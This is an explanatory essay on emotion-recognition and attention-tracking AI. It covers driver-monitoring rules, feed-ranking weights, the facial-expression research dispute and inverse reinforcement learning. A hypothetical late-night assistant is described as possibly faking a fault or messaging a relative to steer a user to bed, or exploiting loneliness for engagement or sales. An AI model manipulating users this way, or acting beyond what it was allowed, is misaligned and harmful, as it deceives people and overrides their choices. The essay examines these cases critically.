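# Can AI systems that monitor users' emotions and attention be trusted to act in their interest?

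## What these systems observe and what they do with it

Some AI systems estimate what a person feels or pays attention to, and use that estimate to choose what to show, say or do. Engineers call the field affective computing, or emotion AI. Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from outward signs such as the face, the voice, the wording of a message or the pulse. An attention measure is a proxy for what a person attends to, such as gaze direction, seconds spent on an item or scrolling speed. Makers generally present these products as a service to the user, such as a warning to a driver before a crash, a slower explanation for a pupil or a feed matched to a reader's taste. Whether the user can rely on that depends on several inferences that lead from a reading to an action.

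### The signals

Some systems record where a person's eyes point, how their facial muscles move, how fast their heart beats and how much their skin sweats. The EU has required one such system, a device that warns distracted drivers, in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). According to Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On*, the warning must come within 6 seconds of the driver looking away at speeds of 20 to 49 km/h, and within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. Manufacturers may choose the technology, and the law requires neither facial recognition nor a camera facing the driver, though the French government's information site, Service Public, describes a driver-facing camera behind the steering wheel.

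The technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 13.7.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2023) cover long visual distraction but leave cognitive distraction to requirements that the Commission plans to adopt by July 2027. The device therefore does not have to detect that a driver is distracted if she stares straight ahead while thinking about a quarrel. The Commission also concedes that interpreting human behaviour "always has a level of uncertainty", so it lets testers repeat a test with a variation of the distracted behaviour.

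Other devices monitor emotions. Visitors to China's World AI Conference in July 2026 could try a ring that turns the wearer's emotional state into digital feedback, according to 第一财经 (Yicai) in *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026). A month earlier, at a business meeting in Dalian, the Chinese company CEC showed Cloud Brain, a system that assesses emotional and cognitive condition from the face, eye movements and body language, according to IANS's *AI and robotics will deepen human-machine understanding* (2026). Meta has filed a patent for a wearable that would listen for sighs and laughter, but the company told eWeek that a filing is not evidence of a coming product (*Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions*).

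*egoEMOTION* (Jammot, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study, gives a better idea of what glasses can pick up. Its 43 participants wore Meta's research glasses, which filmed each eye 90 times a second, tracked head movement and took the pulse through a sensor the researchers had built into the nose pad. The participants watched nine short film clips and then did seven activities chosen to stir different emotions, including eating three nasty jelly beans, playing a horror game and writing a letter to someone they had lost. After each task they divided 100 per cent among eight emotions and a neutral option. The researchers judged the computer's estimates against these answers, so "emotion" in such a study means what people report about themselves.

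Behaviour needs no special sensor. An app can log what its user does with each item, including how long she looks at it before scrolling on, which the trade calls dwell time. Web analytics tools go further and treat "rage-clicks", cursor pauses and hasty exits as signs of frustration or boredom, as Quartz's *5 creepy ways AI is studying your emotions right now* describes. The social network X (2026) has published the code of its For You feed, so that the use of such signals is open to inspection there. The system fetches the user's recent history of likes, replies and shares. It gathers candidate posts, partly from accounts she follows and partly from elsewhere. A neural network then predicts, for each post, how likely she is to like it, reply to it, linger on it, share it, mute its author, report it and so on. Finally the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

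score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and shares have positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones, and the posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

The weights strongly affect how posts rank. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code from August 2026, lists 0.5 for a predicted like, 5 for a predicted reply and 0.004 for each predicted second of dwell time. In an invented example, the network gives a pleasant post a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and gives an infuriating post 2 per cent and 6 per cent. On those two terms, the pleasant post scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15, and the infuriating post ranks higher with 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.31. The real sum has about sixty terms, with further adjustments after it, so two real posts might rank differently.

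Some systems also analyse conversation, both what people say and how they say it. ISACA, a professional association for information technology, notes that software can use pitch, speed and choice of words to judge whether a caller is bored or upset, and that call centres use this to help staff adapt their replies. The tutoring agent that Yicai's reporter tried at the Chinese conference analyses the learner's voice and words, uses her mood as one input in deciding how to teach, and adjusts its phrasing and pace accordingly.

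AI systems can infer a user's mood from text alone. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that AI can now read emotion and intent in workplace chat, a use that some laws restrict. A chatbot can do the same because its language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, in which people describe their troubles and others reply, and so it learns which words go with which moods. If someone types "still up, everyone else has gone to bed hours ago", a human reader would form a guess about how she feels, and a model can too, without a picture or a heart rate. Replies that grow shorter over an hour, more typing errors than usual, or a third mention of a friend who has not called would add to the evidence. An app needs permission to use a phone's camera, but the phone has no similar permission setting for a chatbot that draws conclusions from what the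 user was going to type anyway.

### Preference, interest and engagement

A preference is a person's ranking of some options above others, whether or not she acts on it. She can prefer an early night to another hour of videos and still watch the videos. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what she chooses or does, and a stated preference is one she reports when asked.

The video app TikTok uses both revealed preferences and something close to stated ones. TikTok (2023) says that recommendation systems in general consider "user preferences as expressed through interactions with the app", and that its own counts finishing a longer video as a strong indicator. New users can also pick categories such as pets or travel, and anyone can press on a video and tap "Not Interested". Watching produces far more data than these choices do, since users tap "Not Interested" much less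 often than they watch videos. A researcher told the Mozilla Foundation that TikTok tracks watch time to the millisecond, while users do not know how long they tend to spend on a video they like.

Engagement is measured use of a product: session length, clicks, replies and return visits. It is easy to mistake engagement for preference because the same log is used as evidence of both. The log records how often a user replies, but she may not like what she replies to. X's documentation treats engagement as preference without comment when it calls the weighted sum of predicted actions a "relevance score".

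A person's interest is what is good for her, which may differ from what she chooses, says or feels at the moment. TikTok uses the word differently, and by a user's interests it means the subjects that hold her attention. A man trying to give up gambling may have a strong interest in betting videos in TikTok's sense, even though seeing them is bad for him.

### From a sign to an action

A woman is still writing to an AI assistant at one in the morning, long after her work question was settled. She has mentioned her quiet flat twice, and her sentences are getting shorter. The assistant infers that she is tired and lonely. It can suggest that she go to sleep, keep the conversation going, or offer her something to buy.

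Meta's agent Muse, which began to reach users in the United States in September 2026, works through a chat window and takes the initiative more than an ordinary chatbot does, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) notes that it also deals with email and shopping, so the same system can handle a user's conversations and purchases. Using AI late at night is not unusual, at least among teenagers. Screenagers' *Chatbots Are in Our Kids' Beds (Literally)*, a post from a campaign on children's screen use, cites a 2026 study in which up to 22 per cent of teenagers used AI apps between ten at night and four in the morning.

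To get from the woman's messages to an action that serves her, the assistant needs four inferences:

1. From sign to state: her wording shows that she is tired and lonely.
2. From state or behaviour to preference: since she is lonely and keeps writing, she wants to go on talking.
3. From preference to interest: since she wants to go on talking, going on is good for her.
4. From interest to permitted action: since it is good for her, the assistant may bring it about, in this way and without asking.

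Each of them can fail while the others hold. If she is a nurse on a night shift, wide awake and terse because she is typing with one thumb, the assistant has misread her state, even if everything it believes about tired and lonely people is right. Something like this seems to happen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, reported that hundreds of people had received unprompted advice to rest from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which has no sensor monitoring them. Some found it thoughtful. One said that it often came at about 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix, and the bioengineer Jan Liphardt suggested that the model might merely be repeating a phrase common in its training data. If Liphardt is right, Claude was not detecting tiredness at all, and the users who felt that it had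 noticed something were inferring this themselves.

The assistant can also read her state correctly but misjudge what she wants. She may be tired and lonely but still writing because she wants to finish a complaint to her landlord, not because she wants company. A similar error affected many more people on X. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, told 404 Media (2026) that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". X had logged the replies correctly but wrongly treated them as a sign that people wanted more. It then raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts, which Bier said cut the material that provokes anger by an order of magnitude.

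Suppose instead that she does want to talk, and would say so, but has to drive at six. The assistant knows what she wants, and its only mistake would be to assume that this is good for her. Even if it correctly concludes that sleep would be best, that doesn't justify doing whatever gets her to bed. It could tell her that it is late, fake a technical fault, or write to her sister. Any of these could result in her being asleep by half past one, but most people would object to the last two.

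A car's distraction warning can serve its user's interests more easily than a general AI assistant can. It detects only whether the driver has looked away from the road for a few seconds. Almost no driver wants a collision or would benefit from one, and the device only gives a signal, so the driver stays in control. A general assistant has no short list of states to detect and no single harm to prevent, and it can do much more than alert the user.

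Even if the reading at one in the morning is perfectly accurate, the assistant still has to choose among its three actions, and the choice depends on what its developer has built it to achieve. If the goal is for her to feel rested tomorrow, her tiredness is a reason to suggest sleep. If the goal is minutes of use, her loneliness is a reason to ask one more warm question, because a lonely person is more likely to answer, and her tiredness may make it harder for her to stop. If the goal is sales, the assistant can present a heavy blanket or a paid subscription as a comfort to someone who may be too tired to compare prices. The estimate, "tired and lonely", is the same in each case, and a more precise one would make all three approaches more effective. Good emotion recognition alone is therefore no evidence that a system acts in the user's interest.

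A system's action alone does not show whether it serves the user's interest either. For a user in despair, continuing the conversation might be the kindest response, and an offer might be for a train ticket to her sister's. Even advice to sleep could have a selfish motive. Some people online suspected that Anthropic was telling users to sleep to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought this unlikely, since the company had just made a deal for a large amount of extra capacity, but a user could not have ruled it out from the words "get some rest" alone.

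## How far emotion and attention can be read from outward signs

When the assistant infers loneliness from a few short messages sent at one in the morning, it relies on a link between outward signs and inner states. Some people would object even to a flawless reading, but a system that misjudges its user's state can help her only by luck. Psychologists have studied this link mainly in the face. Most accept that faces carry some information about feelings, but they disagree about whether a person or a machine can identify an emotion from a single face.

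### The dispute over facial expression

Charles Darwin argued in 1872 that humans express emotions through inherited facial movements, and a century later the American psychologist Paul Ekman looked for evidence of this in remote societies. Ekman and Wallace Friesen asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised faces posed by Americans, as Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Many psychologists took this as proof that six "basic" emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) have the same facial signals everywhere.

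Ekman and Friesen also drew up the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered list of the movements that facial muscles can make. In this scheme, raised cheeks with lifted lip corners count as a happy face, and a lowered brow with tightened eyelids counts as an angry one. The theory is convenient for engineers because, if it holds, a camera only has to detect these movements and a program can look up the emotion. The theory allows for people who hide or exaggerate what they feel. It requires only that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough otherwise, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl.

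Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four colleagues from psychology, neuroscience and computer science concluded in 2019 that facial expressions do not reliably show what people feel. They had reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The release quotes them as saying, "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". They concluded the same about inferring anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown. Barrett argues that expressions vary with the person, the culture and the situation. An angry man may scowl, widen his eyes or even laugh, and a scowling man may just be concentrating.

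Two quantities can settle much of this dispute. Reliability is how often the emotion produces the sign, and specificity is how often the sign means that emotion:

reliability = P(sign | emotion)

specificity = P(emotion | sign)

Most people with flu have a fever, so fever is a fairly reliable sign of flu. It is not a specific sign, because many other illnesses also cause it. (Doctors use "specificity" differently, to mean the share of healthy people a test correctly clears.) In the 2019 review, reliability of 70 per cent or more counted as strong.

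For *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues measured both quantities in 604 photographs of professional actors. The photographs came from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given each actor a detailed scene to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers had 839 people rate the written scenes for 13 emotions without seeing the photographs, and assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders then recorded the actors' facial movements by hand, because they had found that the software the researchers wanted to use consistently got certain movements wrong.

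For each photograph they calculated how well the actor's face matched the textbook expression:

m = 2 × (movements found in both faces) / (movements in the actor's face + movements in the textbook face)

If an actor makes four movements, the textbook lists three, and two are the same, then m = 4/7, or 0.57. Most emotions had a median score below 0.4, which the researchers classed as weak. Only fear (0.44), surprise (0.44) and happiness (0.50) had both moderate reliability and moderate specificity. Awe scored 0.63, but that was based on two scenes, and the textbook face for awe appeared too often with other emotions. The actors scowled in only about 30 per cent of the angry scenes, and about half of all scowls came in scenes of other emotions. A program that equated scowling with anger would have missed the anger in about 70 per cent of the angry scenes, and about half of its reports of anger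 would have been wrong.

Le Mau and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenes to see whether stronger feelings produce clearer faces. Reliability did not improve, and the average share of textbook faces that belonged to the wrong emotion rose from 58 to 77 per cent, perhaps because intense scenes evoke several emotions at once. They also asked other groups to rate the faces, either alone or together with the scene. Ratings of the face with its scene correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). People who knew the scene relied on it more than on the actor's face.

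These were still photographs of people acting, so they directly show how skilled performers portray emotions, not how people look when they feel them. But the figures agree with a meta-analysis that Le Mau and colleagues cite. Across its 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, people showed the expected expression in an average of 22 per cent of their emotional episodes.

In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), including Barrett, examined whether people everywhere read faces alike. The Hadza live in northern Tanzania and, when the researchers visited in 2016, still got most of their food by hunting and gathering. The researchers showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza and 45 Americans and asked them to say in their own words what each person was feeling. Americans gave the expected emotion word 73 per cent of the time and the Hadza 24 per cent. About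 two thirds of the Hadza called the scowling face angry, but "angry" was also their most common emotion word for the wrinkled nose, the gasp and the pout. They often named an action instead of a feeling, saying that the pouting person was crying or the smiling one was laughing.

Vocabulary may explain part of the gap, since a Hadza dictionary the researchers consulted had only 21 words that clearly referred to mental states. In their second experiment, 54 Hadza and 48 Americans heard a short story that named an emotion and then chose between two faces, so they did not have to find a word themselves. The Hadza picked the expected face about 80 per cent of the time when the two faces differed in both pleasantness and level of excitement, but only 64 per cent of the time when the faces were alike in both respects, as with anger and fear. The Americans scored 90 and 87 per cent respectively,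 and guessing would give 50.

The Hadza could therefore tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones well, but were much worse at telling anger from fear. This casts some doubt on the early work in Papua New Guinea, because Ekman and Friesen also let people choose between two or three faces, and they could have picked many of the right ones by pleasantness alone. But the Hadza were judging photographs of Western-style poses, and they had less experience of such tests than the Americans. Gendron and colleagues also did not record what expressions the Hadza make when they are angry.

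### What defenders of expression research reply

Both experiments used posed faces, which defenders of the view that expressions are shared across cultures regard as their main weakness. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people in different cultures produce expressions and found that spontaneous expressions were largely alike, while posed ones varied more. Athletes at the 2004 Olympics made similar faces at the moment of victory or defeat wherever they came from, but within a few seconds those from more collectivist cultures began to mask their feelings more than the others did. A camera fast enough to catch the first reaction might therefore avoid some cultural differences.

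However, an expression can be common to all cultures without being specific to one emotion. The same review includes a study of 72 infants, aged 11 months, from European-American, Japanese and Chinese families. Researchers restrained the babies' arms to make them angry and used a growling toy gorilla to frighten them. They found no clear link between either emotion and a particular face in any of the groups. If babies in all three cultures make much the same face in fear as in anger, a program cannot tell from the face which emotion they feel.

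Some defenders of the link between faces and emotions have given up the idea that each emotion has a single facial expression. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, propose that individual facial movements reflect particular judgements about an event, such as whether it is sudden, unpleasant or beyond one's control. They filmed 20 professional actors expressing short bursts of emotion and found many of the movements that this theory predicts. *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, identified 13 distinct facial patterns, some shared by two emotions. It identified none for five of the emotions, including admiration.

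The best evidence for the defenders is in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded people by webcam, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, as they watched short clips of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers reported what they felt by choosing from 34 emotions. This produced 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 clips, which the researchers searched for statistical patterns without assuming which face goes with which feeling. Averaged over many viewers, facial expressions predicted the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, and they distinguished at least 12 kinds of feeling.

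The researchers also used the same data to compare cultures. A model trained on American reactions made useless predictions when applied to Japanese faces (a correlation of 0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.67 after the researchers corrected for how strongly each group moves its faces. So the Japanese viewers seem to have made largely the same movements as the Americans, but less strongly. This is evidence against the idea that each culture invents its own expressions, though the Japanese group had only 61 members.

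When one viewer's face was used instead of an average, the correlation with the average feeling fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. People feel differently about the same clip, so one person's face may reveal more about that person's feelings than about the average. Cowen and colleagues could not establish how much more, because they did not know how consistently people report their own feelings. They had also told participants to use their faces expressively, which few people do when alone with a phone, because people in a pilot study said they had held back. Several of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion AI, and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

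The two camps disagree less than they seem to when it comes to judging a product. A film studio that records a thousand viewers can probably learn which scenes amuse or disgust them, but an assistant must judge how one user is reacting in the moment. Learning her habits from months of her reactions might help, but averages across viewers are not evidence that this works.

### Current systems and their labels

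If the face is not enough, engineers can add other signals. To grade the results they often use the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of real cases that the system finds) with precision (the share of its reports that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In egoEMOTION, the laboratory study with research glasses, Jammot and colleagues tested whether a program could identify the strongest of nine states in a person whose data it had never seen. With all sensors combined, it scored an average of 0.46, where 1 is perfect and random guesses scored 0.11. Signals from the glasses alone did just as well, while the devices that measured heart activity, sweat and breathing reached only 0.24. With the glasses, the program scored 0.65 for disgust and 0.55 for fear, but only 0.12 for excitement, which was below chance for that state. On the easier task of telling whether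 the person's feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, it scored 0.77 with all sensors, against 0.55 for chance.

Head movement alone scored 0.44, almost as high as all the signals combined. The program may have been recognising activities rather than emotions, since a person who is painting moves differently from one who is playing a horror game. Jammot and colleagues concede this possibility but point out that head movement worked better for the film clips, during which everyone sat and watched, than for the activities. All 43 participants were between 19 and 29 years old, and most were students, so the scores may not carry over to other groups, such as nursing home residents.

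*MuMTAffect* (Seikavandi, Narcizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combined gaze, pupil size, facial movements and sweat in data from people who had watched clips of a talking face. The model sorted pleasantness and excitement into three levels each, scoring 0.50 for pleasantness and 0.48 for excitement. Random guessing among three equally common levels would score about 0.33. When the researchers also gave the model the emotion displayed in the clip, the scores rose to 0.55 and 0.59. Like the people who rated Schatz's actors, the model did better when it had information about the situation. Seikavandi and colleagues describe reliable performance on new users as an open problem.

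These scores measure agreement with a label, so their meaning depends on who supplied it. Jammot and colleagues used the wearer's own report. Other researchers pay strangers to look at a face and say what the person seems to feel. This is quicker and allows much larger collections, but a network trained on such labels learns to predict what an observer would guess. Cowen and colleagues, for example, used a network trained on 342,546 ratings that English speakers in India gave to faces on YouTube.

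Observers can badly misjudge how someone feels. Klaus Scherer and Ceschi studied 110 airline passengers who had just reported lost luggage. The passengers rated their own moods. The airline's agents also rated the passengers' moods, and a panel of judges rated 40 of the passengers from video clips. Smiles that psychologists regard as genuine correlated strongly with good humour as the agents and judges rated it, but only weakly with good humour as the passengers reported it. A program trained on the judges' ratings could therefore have matched them almost perfectly and still labelled annoyed passengers as cheerful.

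Even when observers agree on what a face expresses, the person may feel something else. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, people in six countries gave matching labels to the expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including boredom, pain and triumph. That is good evidence of a shared understanding of faces, but not of what each person felt. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, note that observers recognise posed faces much more accurately than spontaneous ones. They add that for some collections of actors' expressions, nobody compared the observers' ratings with what the actors had felt. A program that scores well on such a collection may have learned only the conventions of acting.

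Self-reports are a better standard for a product that is supposed to serve its user, but they also have faults. Participants in egoEMOTION had to remember how they had felt over several minutes, and the program's label was only the strongest emotion in their answer. Someone who had written to a dead grandmother and reported 40 per cent sadness, 30 per cent contentment and 30 per cent awe would count as sad.

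Language models raise the same problem with labels. If a model's inferences about mood from chat messages are scored against other readers' judgments, a high score shows only that the model interprets messages as people generally do. Most readers might agree that "still up, everyone else has gone to bed hours ago" sounds lonely, but the nurse who typed it on a quiet night shift might be content. A chatbot has an advantage over a camera here because it can ask her how she feels.

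### Attention and liking

The time someone spends looking at something doesn't alone show why they are looking. Attention may seem easier to measure than emotion, because a camera can follow the eyes and an app can time how long a post stays on the screen. But people look longer at things that alarm, confuse or disgust them, as well as at things they enjoy. A driver slows down to stare at a crash. A patient reads the warning on a packet of pills three times because she can't work out whether it applies to her.

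Psychologists separate arousal, how stirred up a person is, from valence, how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Amusement and disgust can both be high in arousal but have opposite valence. Jammot and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Gaze direction was their best single signal for predicting whether arousal was high or low (a score of 0.78, against 0.64 for chance) but their worst for predicting valence (0.63, against 0.55). These results support the distinction without proving it, because the signals differed little in how well they predicted arousal, and the researchers analysed where people looked, not how long they lingered on an item. Pupil size (0.73) and head movement (0.75) predicted valence better, so a pair of glasses that records them can partly make up for what gaze misses.

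Dwell time alone cannot distinguish enjoyment from distress. Under the published weights for X's feed, a post with a predicted viewing time of 30 seconds gains 30 × 0.004 = 0.12 points, slightly more than it would gain from a 20 per cent chance of a like. It gains the same points for that time whether the reader enjoys the post or is appalled by it. The negative weights for blocks and reports correct this only partly, because many people who dislike a post neither block nor report it.

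### Rare states and false alarms

Even a detector far better than those in the laboratory runs into trouble when it looks for something rare. Suppose that an app has 10,000 users, of whom 100 are in distress. Its detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the rest:

- Correct alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alerts: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- All alerts: 90 + 495 = 585
- Share of alerts that are right: 90 / 585 ≈ 15 per cent

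The app classifies nearly 95 per cent of its users correctly, but about 85 per cent of the people it flags are not in distress. This happens because 5 per cent of the many users who are not in distress is far more people than 90 per cent of the few who are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 users were in distress, the detector would raise 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds would be right. With only 100 in distress, the developer would have to cut the share of other users wrongly flagged from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half of the alerts to be right.

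The alerts are still informative. A flagged user is about fifteen times as likely to be in distress as a user picked at random, and only 10 of the 9,415 users the app does not flag are in distress. Whether the alerts are accurate enough depends on what happens after one, since mistakenly asking a user a gentle question does less harm than mistakenly calling the police.

The same arithmetic affects the figures for facial expressions, because specificity depends on how common an emotion is. In Schatz's photographs anger was very common: 128 of the 604 scenes belonged to it, about 21 per cent. If the actors scowled in 30 per cent of those scenes, and half of all scowls came from other scenes, they must have scowled in roughly 8 per cent of the others. Now imagine someone who scowls at these rates but is angry only 2 per cent of the time. The share of her scowls that mean anger is then

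(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.08) ≈ 7 per cent

and not 50. Laboratory scores can flatter a product for the same reason. Researchers choose tasks that stir strong feelings, so those feelings are common in their data, whereas a device that someone wears all day will mostly record hours in which not much happens.

Repeated checks make false alarms harder to avoid. If the distress detector checks each user once a day, and its errors on different days are independent, a user who is fine throughout has about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alert within 30 days. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so that someone who always types tersely, or whose face looks gloomy at rest, would get false alerts repeatedly while others would get hardly any.

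## Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

The assistant's second inference is about what a person wants, based on what she feels or does. People usually act for reasons, so their choices are evidence of their preferences, and economists have long used them that way. But different preferences can lead to the same choice, and a more detailed record of the choice may not help to tell them apart.

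A woman might open a video app at eleven every night and watch until two. *Why we postpone sleep*, an article on bedtime procrastination, describes three patterns that Nauts and colleagues found among people who go to bed late. Some do it deliberately, to reclaim some freedom at the end of the day. Some lose track of time. Others, perhaps especially people with insomnia, put off going to bed because they dread lying awake. The app's log could look the same in all three cases, but a reminder to sleep might annoy the first person, help the second and make the third more anxious.

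### Wants and planners

Engineers call the attempt to infer wants from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. They represent what a person wants by a reward function, R, a formal stand-in for her preferences that gives each action in each situation a number, with higher numbers for what she wants more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a second component, the planner, p. It covers everything that turns wants into acts, including reasoning, habits, biases and forgetfulness. Together the two produce a policy, π, which is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation:

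p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn how a person behaves (π), and has to work out what the person wants (R) without knowing how the person turns wants into actions (p). This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

Some invented figures for the woman with the video app illustrate this. Going to bed counts as zero. In the first two explanations below, the next video gives her 4 units of pleasure before two o'clock and 2 afterwards, when she is drowsy. Each video also makes her more tired the next day.

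| Viewer | What she wants (R) | How she acts on it (p) | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Tomorrow's tiredness costs her 3 units per video | She weighs pleasure and cost correctly | Leaving her alone |
| Short-sighted | Tomorrow's tiredness costs her 6 units per video | She counts tomorrow's cost at half its size | Helping her stop earlier |
| Perverse | The exact opposite of what the contented viewer wants | She always picks the worse option | Stopping the videos before two and starting them after |
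| Indifferent | Nothing matters to her | She watches until two out of habit, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |

All four viewers leave the same log, because each watches two videos and stops. The contented viewer gains 4 − 3 = 1 from each of the first two videos and would lose 1 on the next, so she stops. The short-sighted viewer loses 2 on each of the first two (4 − 6), but she halves the cost in her mind, so each seems to her a gain of 1. She then stops for the same reason as the contented viewer. The perverse viewer loses 1 on each of the first two videos and would gain 1 by watching another, so she is wrong both to watch the first two and to stop there.

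Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a rule for turning rewards into behaviour, that links the two. This is because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, as when someone keeps watching out of habit regardless of what they want. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not change the result.

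This ambiguity matters when a system has to act on its guess about what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best result a system could have achieved and its actual result. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that still fits the evidence.

Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2020), asked the AI researcher Rohin Shah how anyone could distinguish a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences from a person who has the opposite preferences and always does the worst thing by those preferences. Shah agreed that nobody can without additional assumptions.

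The problem comes from not knowing the planner. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who knows that a person always acts optimally and who can choose the environments she acts in. A small number of experiments is then enough to recover her reward function, up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects her choices. The exception is a person who cares about nothing, since any behaviour would suit her equally well. If the video app could be sure that its users always chose what was best by their own standards, it could learn what they wanted by varying what it offered them, but the short-sighted viewer shows why it can't be sure.

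### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Nobody would take the perverse viewer seriously. She seems a far-fetched explanation, and scientists who face several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that rule, known as Occam's razor, would solve the problem. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out, and argued as follows:

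1. Take any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, including the true one. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the pair into a description of the behaviour. So the behaviour takes hardly more space to describe than the pair.
2. Another short instruction turns the description of the behaviour into a trivial pair. For example, the person wants nothing and behaves like this regardless. Or she gets one point for whatever she happens to do at each moment, and always does what earns the most points.
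3. The trivial pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation there is.
4. Any pair also has an opposite, which reverses both what the person wants and how she acts on it. Writing it down takes only two extra minus signs.

A program that looks for the simplest explanation therefore has no good basis for choosing the contented viewer over the perverse one, and may well choose the indifferent one. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could devise a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language in which the short instructions really are short. They also found that similar trivial solutions survive when explanations that take a long time to compute are penalised.

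They also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the trivial ones, because a realistic account of a person has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of those shoppers would need a separate figure for each product. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity counts against the true explanation. Even if it is wrong, simplicity can't settle whether the woman wants the videos or hates them.

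People still constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs that observation alone cannot establish, about which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Examples are that people usually try to get what they want and that few people enjoy exhaustion. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a simple assumption can single out a complicated reward function.

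People do not share all the assumptions needed to infer wants from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. A company that infers its users' wants from their behaviour has to choose between such assumptions, so its inferences depend on a judgement about its users as well as on measurement.

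### People who discount the future

Knowing the planner doesn't always solve the problem either. Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so people's preferences can reverse as an event approaches.

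Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits +30 and going home 0. If k = 1, the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and before buying the plan looks worthwhile:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is the immediate step, and the sum changes:

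−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now she would rather go home. The same reward function can produce three kinds of behaviour, depending on how she deals with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to her original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and does not buy it.

The same behaviour can also come from different reward functions, even if the observer knows that the person is naive and knows exactly how she discounts. A second customer, who is not in Skalse and Abate's example, might enjoy being a member (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no benefit from it later (0). To both customers, buying looks worth 1 and, once they have bought, exercising looks worth −1, so both buy a membership and go home. But without discounting, the first would gain 30 − 16 = 14 by exercising,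 and the second would lose 1. An assistant meant to serve their long-term good should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it cannot tell from their behaviour which is which.

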